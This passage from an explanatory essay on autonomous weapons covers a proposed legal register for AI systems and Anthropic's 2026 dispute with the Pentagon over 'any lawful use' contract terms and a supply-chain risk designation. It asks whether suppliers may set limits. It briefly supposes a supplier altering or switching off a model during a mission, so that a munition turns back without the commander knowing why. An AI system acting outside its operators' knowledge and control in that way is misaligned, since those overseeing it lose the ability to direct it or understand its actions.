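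Better records would help an inquiry sort this out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, as legal objects tied to identified persons. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms as it happened. With such a register, an inquiry could establish within minutes whose authority the munition was acting under. It would still have to work out whether three people within 40 metres had been a reasonable limit, and what the major knew about the camera.

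### May a supplier set limits?

So far the limits have come from governments and commanders, but in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep some of its own. On 9 January, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States.

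In February and March the Pentagon retaliated with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results so far. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

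On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases are about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, so they do not settle whether companies ought to set terms of their own.

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them, not software companies, are accountable for a war. A company also knows nothing about any particular mission. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might discover during an operation that one part of the system would not do what the others required.

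However, a supplier may know better than anyone where its model fails, and it can refuse a use before any commander is under pressure. "Any lawful use" is also a very loose standard, since a lawful attack can still be a bad idea.

If a supplier refuses a particular use before it signs a contract, the armed force loses one possible tool and can buy another. If the supplier can alter or switch off the model during a mission, it can stop an attack independently of the commander, and the munition might turn back from the launcher for reasons nobody in the headquarters knows about. The appeals court's concern about influence over the models applies much more strongly to this power to intervene during a mission than to a refusal before the contract.

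A supplier's knowledge matters to the delegation even if the final contract omits the supplier's terms. Suppose the maker of the recognition software warns that it often fails to detect people under canvas. If the contract allows any lawful use, the major is legally free to use the software anyway. But after the deaths under the awning, a court would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with that warning, and it would not be enough for the major to answer that the contract permitted the strike.
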